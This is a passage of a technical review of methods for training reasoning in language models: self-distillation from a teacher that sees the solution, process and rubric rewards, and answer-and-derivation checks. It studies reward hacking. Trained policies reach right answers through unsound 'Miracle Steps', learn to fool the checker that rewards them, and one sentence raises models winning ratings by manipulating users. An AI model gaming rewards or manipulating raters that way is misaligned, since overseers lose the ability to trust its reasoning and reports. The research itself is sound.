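Such a loss could arise because the search discards most bad steps before the policy has to continue from them. Training on the selected solutions can make good steps more likely, which helps with or without the search. But few of the partial solutions in that training contain the policy's own mistakes, so it is rarely trained to recover from them. When the policy is later used without the search, a single bad step can leave it in a position that was rare in training.

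## Token-level rewards from a teacher that has seen the solution

Unlike guided search, on-policy self-distillation keeps the policy's mistakes in its training data. The policy, or student, generates rollouts unaided, and the teacher is a copy of the same model with the reference solution in its prompt.

### How the method works

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method, which two research groups proposed within days of each other. Each update has four stages:

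1. The student reads the question and writes a rollout, which the original version cuts off at 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher reads the question, the solution and the rollout. It writes nothing, but computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in the rollout.
3. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the student's, computed without the solution.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer together. In the original version, the teacher's parameters never change.

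For a token y_t that the student wrote, the comparison amounts to a reward of

r_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y\*, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student, x is the question, y\* is the solution and y_<t is the rollout so far. The table applies this to two points in a solution to the fraction problem from the first section, with invented and rather extreme probabilities. Each continuation stands for a single token.

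| Text so far | Continuation | Teacher | Student | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | "The numerator is 14" | 0.95 | 0.05 | +2.9 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | The next line of algebra | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.9 |
| … x = 14 | "Wait, let me check" | 0.01 | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| … x = 14 | Stop | 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.1 |

Stating the answer early earns a large reward, even though the student has no grounds for it yet. The algebra that would have justified the answer receives an equally large penalty, and checking a correct result is also penalised.

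The method is promising because it can reward the student for checking its work after a mistake. Suppose the student has wrongly reached x = 7. A teacher with the solution might give "Wait, let me check" a probability of 0.60, while the student gives it 0.10, which makes the reward +1.8. The error is in the student's own text, so the student could in principle learn to spot it. This works only if the teacher gives checking a higher probability after errors than after correct steps.

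These rewards don't encourage padding the way summed PRM scores do. The average reward at any position, taken over the student's choices, is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it is never above zero. Once the student matches the teacher in giving "14" a probability of 0.95 after "The numerator is", the reward for that token is zero.

At the start of training, the teacher and student share the same parameters, so the sum of the rewards over a rollout is what Xia and colleagues call hint reliance, with the solution as the hint. Their method penalises hints that make hint reliance high, whereas self-distillation reinforces the tokens that the solution makes more likely.

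Versions of the method differ in how they use the comparison. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) adds the log-ratio to an ordinary reward for completing the task. The original version has no task reward. It minimises the forward KL divergence, which sums p_T · log(p_T / p_S) over the whole vocabulary and so also adjusts tokens that the student didn't write. It caps each token's term at 0.05. The early answer's term would be 0.95 × 2.9, or about 2.8, so the cap applies. A capped term no longer changes with the student's probability, so the cap removes the push towards that token and weakens the incentive for the crudest kind of shortcut.

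Much of self-distillation's appeal is that it takes little compute. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps separately with self-distillation and GRPO. Self-distillation raised its accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO raised it to 37.1% in 114 GPU-hours. On the larger 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, however, self-distillation lowered accuracy by 2.2 and 3.3 points, while GRPO left both within a point of where they started.

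### Why the student cannot match the teacher

The student is imitating predictions that depend on something it can't see. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, set out a result from Yang and colleagues (2026), who express the problem as

I(y_t ; y\* | x, y_<t) > 0

This quantity is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the solution helps to predict the teacher's next token, given the question and the text so far. If it is above zero, no student that sees only the question and the text so far can reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly.

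For example, the fraction problem might have two reference solutions, one that calls the numerator x and one that writes the fraction as 2k/5k. When the teacher is shown the first solution, it begins with x with probability 0.95 and with k otherwise. When it is shown the second, these probabilities are swapped. The student's input doesn't show which solution the teacher has, so the best the student can do is give each opening a probability of 0.5. The average forward KL divergence is then 0.49, which equals the mutual information, and training can't lower it.

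Li, Shi and colleagues say that the student can never close this gap, whatever its capacity, but this holds only when the question doesn't determine which solution the teacher saw. A training set often has just one solution per question, so the student can memorise each pairing and start with x on one problem and k on another. Its training loss then falls towards zero, but it has learned nothing that applies to a new question.

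DemoPSD also describes how training might get there. Each update contains a useful part, which teachers given different solutions would share, and a deviation specific to the solution used. The variance of the deviation is proportional to the mutual information. Early in training, the useful part dominates and accuracy rises quickly. As the student approaches the average of the possible teachers, the useful part shrinks and the deviations increasingly determine what the student learns. If the same question keeps returning with the same solution, its deviations all point the same way and can store the link between question and solution. Accuracy should therefore peak early and then slowly decline.

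Reinforcement learning researchers had already identified a version of this problem, called the imitation gap. According to Robert and Qader's summary, Weihs and colleagues showed that when a teacher acts on information the student lacks, the student learns to average the teacher's actions over that information, which can produce provably poor policies.

A simple example shows why averaging does harm. A prize is behind one of two doors, and a sign in the corridor says which. The teacher already knows, so it goes straight to the right door without reading the sign. A student that imitates the teacher will also ignore the sign, and will choose the wrong door half the time. If the student had been rewarded only for finding the prize, reading the sign would have increased its reward. In mathematics, a student can learn to skip useful checks in the same way, because a teacher with the solution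 rarely needs them.

### How much of the gain needs the solution

When self-distillation raises accuracy, the solution may not be the cause, because the teacher often has another advantage. Qwen3 models can reason at length in a separate block before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. The original method puts the teacher in thinking mode and has the student answer directly. The teacher writes nothing in either mode, but the setting changes its token probabilities, so it would differ from the student even without the solution.

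Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured how much of the gain remains when the teacher hasn't seen the solution. They built a set of 5,319 problems, each with six references that end in the same answer but reveal different amounts of reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that saw one of these references, another problem's answer, or nothing extra. The table gives the trained models' gains in thinking mode, in percentage points. Gains on similar problems are after 100 training steps, and gains on three outside competition sets are after 50.

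| What the teacher saw | Average length (tokens) | Gain on similar problems | Gain on outside problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| The central method and answer | 76 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| The full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The polished solution did best, but well over half of its gain also appeared without a reference. It added 1.3 points on similar problems (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), though this effect was no longer significant after correcting for testing six references. There is better evidence that a reference can help from a second model, SmolLM3-3B, where the full trace added 2.0 points at step 50. By step 100, every version of that model had fallen below its starting accuracy, although the full trace made the drop smaller.

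*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found that showing the teacher the solution could reduce the benefit to the student. The teacher used thinking mode, while the students were trained and tested answering directly. After 100 steps, students scored higher if their teacher had seen only the problem than if it had also seen the solution. The difference was 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively, though the uncertainty interval for the smallest model includes zero. When the students were tested with thinking switched on, the differences were small and inconsistent.

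Some of the lead in direct mode may come from longer answers. Zhang, Chow and colleagues saw a similar lead of 10.8 points for students whose teacher had no reference over students whose teacher had the full trace. The leading students also wrote longer responses, and they fell behind when the researchers graded only about the first 4,000 tokens.

Qiu and Agarwal use the term "reasoning arbitrage" for this pattern, in which the student gets better at answering directly by borrowing from a mode the model already had. In experiments by Li, Xue and colleagues, this kind of training raised direct-mode accuracy from 15.8% to 19.6%, averaged over three sizes of Qwen3. The same models scored 53.5% in thinking mode before training. Training raised the thinking-mode score to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and 55.4% when it did not.

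### Solving with the solution and judging with it

Qiu and Agarwal also tested the teacher directly to find out what it gains from seeing the solution. They collected competition problems that each model had failed in all twelve attempts, then had the model try again in thinking mode with and without the solution. The solution raised accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64%. Providing the solution to a different problem made almost no difference, so the models were using the solution's content.

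Many of the new successes relied heavily on the supplied text. In a blind audit, 33.3% of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution, and only 45.7% were self-contained derivations. On easier problems from the OpenThoughts collection, the figures were 10.0% and 87.5%. Copying seems most common on problems the model can't solve itself, which are also the ones where a developer would most want the teacher to help.

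Seeing the reference solution also helped the models recover from mistakes. The researchers cut off 50 flawed attempts per model just after an error and had the teacher continue. Success rose by 22.5 to 26 points compared with continuing without the solution. But the teacher can succeed without identifying the error, because it can abandon the student's work and follow the reference.

To test whether the teacher could identify errors, they showed it 200 pairs of partial solutions per model, one cut off before an error and the other after it. With the reference solution available, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed ones. It judged both partial solutions correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of pairs, and having the reference solution did not reliably change that rate. Up to a fifth of the replies didn't follow the required format and were counted as wrong, so these figures are somewhat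 too low.

The teacher's probabilities, which training uses instead of its stated verdicts, could still contain a useful signal. Qiu and Agarwal checked whether teacher and student disagreed more on incorrect solutions than on correct ones. In most settings, the disagreement distinguished the two little better than chance. They also had the student write four continuations from a point just before an error, and chose the one whose probability increased most, relative to the student's own, when the solution was provided. For the smallest model, this led to more correct answers than choosing the continuation the student itself preferred, by 5.7 points, but it did not for the two larger models.

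The teacher has the information to favour "Wait, let me check" after x = 7 and not after x = 14, but in these results its probabilities do little, on average, to separate right work from wrong. The researchers acknowledge that an average over hundreds of tokens could hide a few well-placed corrections.

Students in the final experiment trained directly on corrections that a verifier had confirmed. They became better at predicting corrections on new questions but recovered from errors less often than students given ordinary self-distillation. The test had only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the untrained models already solved about 90% of them, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

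### What happens when only the information differs

When teacher and student use the same mode, the privileged information is the only initial difference between them. Li, Xue and colleagues trained five models this way with three kinds of privileged information. The table shows the average accuracy change in points after training, for two limits on rollout length. The last column gives the average KL divergence between teacher and student before training, measured on a larger group of ten models.

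| What the teacher saw | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Initial divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 | 0.108 |
| Another problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.054 |
| The final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 | 0.016 |

Giving the teacher the full solution helped slightly with short rollouts and not at all with longer ones. An unrelated solution shifted the teacher's predictions half as much as the right one, so a sizeable part of the training signal may come from having any worked solution in the prompt, regardless of its content. The final answer shifted the predictions least but did the most harm, so the size of the divergence is a poor guide to the harm.

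Showing the teacher a full reasoning trace as well as the solution did not help. Qwen3-1.7B ended at 30.8%, compared with 35.3% when the teacher saw only the solution and 34.0% before training. The answer also didn't have to be right. In a separate test on problems with whole-number answers, the same model reached 39.9% when the teacher saw correct answers and 40.8% to 42.2% when it saw wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model got worse with both correct and wrong answers. The researchers ran each condition with one training seed and tested on about 120 problems, so differences of two or three points could be noise. But if the student were mainly absorbing answers from the teacher, wrong ones should have noticeably lowered its score.

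### Memorised solutions or lost deliberation

Several groups have seen the early peak and later decline that the theory predicts. After 100 steps with both models in thinking mode, Qiu and Agarwal's students scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy. The decline also appeared without the cap on the loss and with longer rollouts, although Qiu and Agarwal ran those two checks with a single seed.

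Memorised links between questions and solutions are unlikely to explain this decline, because the students saw each of the 3,200 problems only once. In another experiment, the researchers trained on small sets of questions for about 16 passes and tested on the same questions, which should favour memorisation. With a thinking teacher and direct answers, withholding the solution from the teacher still produced the larger gain in four of six comparisons. The mutual-information argument describes what a student could learn from an informed teacher, but these students don't seem to have learned much of it. Longer training on a fixed set of problems could give a different result.

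The other explanation is that the student loses the habit of reconsidering. Robert and Qader cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which privileged information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms, as the teacher discouraged words such as "wait" and "maybe". Zhang, Chow and colleagues confirmed part of this, finding that with all six of their references the teacher gave such words a lower probability than the student did, as in the invented example.

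They also found reasons to doubt that this causes the decline. The teacher discouraged the words both in training set-ups that raised accuracy and in set-ups that lowered it. Weakening the training signal at those words barely changed how often the student used them. Li, Xue and colleagues also found that thinking models wrote 18% more after self-distillation while losing 2.8 points of accuracy, which doesn't look like a model that has simply stopped deliberating. (Whether such words do any checking in the first place is a separate question.)

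### Evidence that the information can carry over

Some students do gain from information they never see. Penaloza and colleagues trained models to use software tools for tasks such as planning a trip or handling a shop's customer requests. The teacher's extra information came from successful attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and was usually the tool calls that model had made. The researchers tested the students on new tasks without that information.

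| Qwen3-8B, tasks completed (%) | Travel planning | Shop requests | Airline requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| With self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |

The models had not trained on the airline domain, so the gain there is hard to attribute to memorised solutions. However, the estimate is imprecise, with only 50 tasks and a standard deviation of 5.7 points across three seeds. On seven other sets of search questions, self-distillation improved the 8-billion-parameter model but made the 4-billion-parameter model clearly worse. Penaloza and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have overfitted to the teacher.

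The researchers also checked for an obvious form of leakage. A few tokens that referred to the privileged information, such as "hint", showed very large differences between teacher and student. Penalising their use made little difference to final performance. This suggests that the student's success did not depend on them, but the researchers did not test for subtler dependence. They also scored each run by its best average over three consecutive checkpoints, which would hide a late decline.

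These experiments differ from the mathematics audits in at least two ways. The students also earned rewards for completing the task, so a habit that worked only with the extra information would have reduced their reward. The information was also easier to recover. If the larger model looked up a customer's account before changing an order, a student can learn to do the same from the conversation it can see.

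In mathematics, the best evidence that showing the teacher a solution can improve the student comes from Purified OPSD, a variant from Shen and colleagues. It also computes predictions from the solution without the question, uses them to estimate how much of the teacher's signal comes from the solution alone, and discounts that part. The gains were small and needed this correction. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with teacher and student both in thinking mode, where a teacher without the solution would produce no update. After 100 steps, the purified version was 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting accuracy, while the standard version was below it. On an OLMo model, changing only the teacher's targets raised the final score from 52.4% to 58.5%, compared with 55.8% before training.

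### Masking the solution and discounting disagreement

Other remedies change the teacher's prompt or limit how closely the student follows the teacher. *MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) hides random parts of the reference solution. For each rollout, it makes several copies of the solution with different parts hidden, computes the teacher's predictions with each, and trains the student on the average. It gives less weight to positions where the average is too noisy to trust, and gradually adjusts which parts it hides most often.

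In the invented example, suppose half of the copies hide everything that gives away the answer, and that on those copies the teacher's probabilities equal the student's. The teacher's average probability of stating 14 early is then 0.50, so the reward for doing so falls only from 2.9 to 2.3. Its average probability of checking x = 14 is 0.055, so that penalty shrinks from −2.3 to −0.6. Averaging greatly reduces the penalty for behaviour that an informed teacher would nearly rule out, but does much less to reduce the reward for stating a leaked answer.

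This fits the reported behaviour. Words of uncertainty became steadily rarer under standard self-distillation, while under MASS their frequency dipped slightly and then recovered. On three competition sets, Qwen3-8B scored 66.0% before training, 69.0% after standard self-distillation and 73.2% after MASS, and three other models made similar gains. The main comparison does not include a teacher without the solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues' students gained a lot from such teachers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement here comes from better use of the solution.

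DemoPSD keeps the full solution in the teacher's prompt and reduces its influence wherever teacher and student disagree strongly. The target for each token is proportional to

π_T^(1−α) · π_S^α

where α rises with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. When they agree, α is zero and the student follows the teacher. In the example, the divergence is 0.49 at the early answer and 0.02 at the check. DemoPSD would therefore hold back the leap to 14 much more than the penalty on checking, the reverse of what averaging does.

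A useful correction also produces strong disagreement between student and teacher. A student that forgets to double the 7 might give the right term a probability of 0.05 where the teacher gives it 0.95. These probabilities are the same as for the leaked answer, so DemoPSD would weaken the correction as much as the leaked answer.

In tests on science questions from four fields, DemoPSD beat both GRPO and SDPO, a related form of self-distillation, by up to 4.2% in accuracy. It also held its accuracy on GPQA, a separate set of science questions, while SDPO's gradually declined. Li, Shi and colleagues emphasise the student's higher entropy, meaning that its next-token probabilities were more spread out. But this is limited evidence of varied reasoning, because Robert and Qader describe a self-distilled model that had higher entropy than its GRPO counterpart but less varied solutions. Its success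 rate on one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### Information the student can reconstruct

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe to show the teacher if the student can reconstruct it from what it has at test time. They take the idea from robotics. In one project, a driving agent learned with access to the exact positions of everything around it, and a second agent with only a camera then learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera images contained the same information. In the corridor example, by contrast, a student that never reads the sign cannot recover the teacher's information.

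By this criterion, final answers and full solutions are the riskiest information to give the teacher, while plans, hints and feedback from running code are safer. One comparison they cite supports this ordering. Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones, and their students scored 5.3 points higher than when the teacher was given the reference solution. The criterion also fits the success with tool calls.

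It fits the finer comparisons less well. A full solution reveals the answer as completely as the answer alone does, yet Li, Xue and colleagues found it much less harmful. Wrong answers, which no student should reconstruct, did no more damage than right ones. Robert and Qader themselves say the literature only partly supports their ranking.

Whether a student can reconstruct something also depends on the student's ability. The review classifies a critique of the student's errors as reconstructible, but in Kara and Ersoy's experiment a separate model wrote the critiques. A student could produce the same critique on its own only if it could already find its own mistakes, which is the ability the training is meant to provide.

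## Whether step rewards make solutions sounder

Rewarding only verified final answers would avoid most of the failures described so far, but a policy can still earn that reward with unsound steps that lead to a right answer. Checking the steps as well could prevent this. Several groups have tested whether step checking makes a policy's reasoning sounder, and their results depend partly on what judged the reasoning. If the checker that gave the reward also evaluates the trained policy, a policy that has learned to fool it will look sound.

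### Right answers from unsound steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems using only an outcome reward. Four annotators then read its solutions to problems from MATH and three sets of competition questions. They judged 152 of the 403 solutions with right answers (38%) unsound. The researchers sorted the faults into six types.

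| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
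| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these are lapses of rigour that many readers would forgive, so the 38% overstates how often the model was lucky. Miracle Steps are more serious. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It tested this pair only at n = 1 before declaring it the only solution.

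To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of problems with the other faults. The researchers think the model had probably memorised many of these answers before reinforcement learning, and that the outcome reward then reinforced the shortcut.

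Chance can't explain these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. But the guesses aren't necessarily memorised answers. The paper lists 13 of the candidates for a problem whose answer is 468, and 12 of them, including 468, are multiples of 13. That looks more like the model guessing from a number in the question than recalling an answer. The researchers call the link with memorisation correlational.

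Stronger models also made unsound arguments. The team picked 32 questions on which the small model had reached all its right answers through unsound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found faults in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were in between. These rates apply to questions chosen because they were easy to get right with bad reasoning, and o4-mini's terse solutions may have made its faults look more common.

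### An early comparison of answers and reasoning

Uesato and colleagues had already measured wrong answers and wrong reasoning separately in 2022. One of their models, trained only on final answers, had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

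They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways, had each version write 96 solutions per problem, and picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
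| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The models in the first two rows give almost the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers makes far more reasoning errors. This comparison is often cited in favour of step rewards, although the second model received none and learned by imitating human-written solutions.

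The last two rows come closer to testing step rewards, and they show no benefit for reasoning. After training on human-written solutions, further training on PRM scores led to about as many reasoning errors as further training on final answers. In both cases a reward model chose the solution, which may account for most of the improvement over majority voting.

Reward models seem to help more when training starts without human-written solutions. Using a reward model's scores instead of final answers as the training signal cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the same method of selection. Although that reward model was trained only on final answers, its predictions for individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the model than recognising right answers,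 which it would have had to compute.

Because people judged the reasoning, a policy could not have scored well just by fooling the reward model. But the 5.5% could be as low as 2.6% or as high as 8.4%, and the 12.4% is even less certain. Uesato and colleagues also expect outcome rewards to look better in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. In other areas, a model can get a good rating by behaving badly, for example by manipulating the user who rates it.

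### Scoring solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues tried to eliminate Miracle Steps by training with a rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ten-point rubrics so that any valid method could satisfy them. They gave points for things like checking conditions and linking each step to the next. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. They used this model's score for the whole solution in place of the outcome reward.

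The researchers first compared how well the rubric model and an existing 7-billion-parameter PRM spotted unsound solutions. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the rubric model scored 0.69 and the PRM 0.38. However, about 18% of the solutions that the rubric model gave full marks were unsound.

After training, the researchers let each policy attempt the 30 problems of AIME 2024 up to 1,024 times. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had a right answer and reasoning that Gemini rated as sound. The outcome-trained policy solved 26.7% and the rubric-trained policy 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 (71%), but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attributed that rise to longer and more detailed solutions.

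Both results rely on Gemini, which had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores for the reward model. The count of Miracle Steps also excludes every solution that Gemini gave full marks. Because training pushed the policy towards full marks, some solutions may have dropped out of the count even though they were still unsound.

The measure based on 1,024 attempts gives a policy many chances to get an unsound solution past the judge, Gemini. Gemini passed 9 of the 304 solutions that human annotators considered unsound, or 3%. If 50 of a policy's attempts at a problem reached the right answer unsoundly, and Gemini passed each with an independent probability of 3%, it would have a 78% chance of passing at least one. Gemini more often made the opposite error, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound, or 17%.

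The human labels give a better test, and a less dramatic result.

| Right answers, as judged by people | Outcome-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound | 152 | 153 |
| Share unsound | 38% | 33% |

Annotators read four solutions per problem from each policy. The rubric-trained policy produced 53 more sound solutions and almost the same number of unsound ones. Rubric training therefore seems to have taught the policy to solve more problems properly without substantially reducing the number of unsound solutions. The four-point fall in the unsound share is small enough to be sampling error.

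### Problems whose true steps are known

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided learned judges by generating their own problems. Each problem starts as a graph in which every quantity depends on others through simple arithmetic, and software turns the graph into a story about, say, the schools in several cities. A program then checks each quantity in a solution against the graph. A step is correct if it uses the right earlier quantities and gets the right value. The process score is the share of the graph's quantities with correct steps.

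They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO with different rewards on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They tested the resulting models on problems with 15 to 20 operations. One reward weighted the answer at 0.2 and the process score at 0.8. A stricter one rewarded a right answer only if every step was correct. The table shows how these two rewards score three invented solutions to a problem with 12 quantities.

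| Solution | Answer only | Mixture | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps correct, right answer | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 9 steps correct, right answer | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 steps correct, wrong answer | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The mixture still gives a high reward for a correct answer reached by luck, but it gives partial credit when the answer is wrong. The strict reward does neither. Padding doesn't increase any of these rewards, because the process score counts only the quantities in the graph.

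Including the process check raised first-attempt success on the longer problems by 4–5%. The researchers also report fewer structural errors, in which a solution's steps don't match the true dependencies. The mixture gave a good balance, and the strict reward improved results further.

The program that gave the process reward also judged the trained models. This is less of a concern than usual with shared checkers because the program compared steps with a known graph, but it can still misjudge soundness. It deducts credit for the missing quantity when a solution correctly merges two steps into one, and it does not penalise an extra false statement if all the required steps are present. Success in the tests also required every step to match, so the gain does not measure an increase in right answers and may partly reflect models learning to write in the expected form.

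### Checking the answer and the derivation

Real problems rarely come with a graph of their true steps. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, used a strong language model as the checker instead. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the PRIME training method from Cui, Yuan and colleagues.) In a preliminary sample of science and mathematics problems, human annotators found that 17% of all responses from a range of models reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The finished benchmark tests whether a checker can spot such flaws in 2,530 expert-labelled solutions.

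For training, they multiplied two verdicts:

R = [answer is right] × [derivation is sound]

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, so a solution gets a reward only if both are true. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, adding the second bracket raised the average score across seven benchmarks from 37.12% to 41.70% for a policy trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, and all seven scores rose. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the average rose from 43.15% to 47.07%, although the score on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

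The size of these gains depended heavily on the checker.

| Source of the reward | 8B policy (%) | 14B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answer only | 37.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer and derivation | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and derivation | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, answer and derivation | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answer and derivation | 41.7 | 47.1 |

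Judging the derivation with the two Qwen checkers had no clear advantage over checking only the answer with GPT-OSS-120B. A developer with a weak checker might therefore do better to improve the answer check first.

Even GPT-OSS-120B caught only 46% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark. It probably did better during training, because Wang, Guo and colleagues had filled the benchmark with solutions on which the model gave inconsistent verdicts. The result still suggests that an imperfect process check can help if it removes some of the reward for bad derivations.

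The final scores measure only whether answers were right, so a policy could not have raised them by fooling the process checker. But this also means they don't show whether the policies' reasoning became sounder. Sounder reasoning is a plausible cause of the gains, but they may also have come from a checker that judged answers more accurately because it worked through the derivation. Expert labels for the trained policies' solutions, like those for the benchmark, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

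### Why these checks held up better

The PRMs that failed earlier could give a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, or with no answer at all. The strict reward and the product rule make that impossible, because the process check can only take away the reward for a right answer. If a policy learned to get every solution past the checker, the reward would depend only on the answer, as it does in training on answers alone. The main drawback is that the checker rejects some sound solutions, and training then makes those solutions less likely.

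Unlike VeriGate, the strict reward and the product rule do not help on problems where every rollout fails, because they apply the process check only to rollouts with correct answers.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue's mixture rewards steps in solutions with wrong answers, but an exact program assigns those rewards. Rubric training instead uses a learned score with no separate answer check, much like the PRM-only runs that collapsed for Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues' policy began to collapse at training step 270, while Mang and colleagues stopped their rubric training at step 200. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the rubric results don't show that longer training would be safe.

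In all three recent studies, each solution also received a single reward, even when the checker evaluated every step, so the reward did not indicate which step had earned or lost it. The gains are therefore better evidence for a stricter standard of success than for crediting steps one by one, which was the original argument for PRMs.

### What final totals can reveal in theory

A theoretical result suggests that step-by-step labels may be less necessary than they seem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared learning from a reward for every step with learning only from each solution's total reward. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the observed totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only the total. It then learns from these estimated step rewards.

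For any policy π, the error in its estimated average total is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of solutions in the data, H is the number of steps in each, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often π takes a given step in a given state and how often the policy that wrote the data did so. The error shrinks as n grows. If C stays fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee. This growth is steep but much slower than exponential.

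The theorem assumes that the solutions are independent samples from one fixed policy and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Its guarantee is useful only if C is reasonably small. That is plausible when many solutions pass through the same states, as in a board game where different moves lead to the same position. For a language model, the state is usually the question plus everything written so far, so every solution has its own sequence of states. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 particular steps, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. Guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on coverage, so the theorem's comparison still holds, but neither guarantee is of much use when C is that large.

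Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. Step labels could still help a lot in practice, since algorithms such as GRPO do not infer step rewards from the total reward. The paper also proves that training can safely reward each step for how much it changes a policy's expected total reward, whereas rewarding the expected total itself can lead to a worse policy. The soft labels of *Math-Shepherd* are closer to rewarding the expected total, since they estimate the chance of success from a step onward.

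The theorem also defines an outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, which is more informative than an answer check. Suppose each sound step in a five-step solution is worth 0.2. A solution that reaches the right answer with two unsound steps has a true total of 0.6, but an answer checker gives it 1, the same as a flawless solution. More answer-check data would not distinguish the two, however much was collected. Defining the true reward as 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise would make the theorem apply to answer checks, but the guarantee would then cover only right answers, and a solution that reached one through a Miracle Step would count as a success.

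## Whether models learn to check their own work

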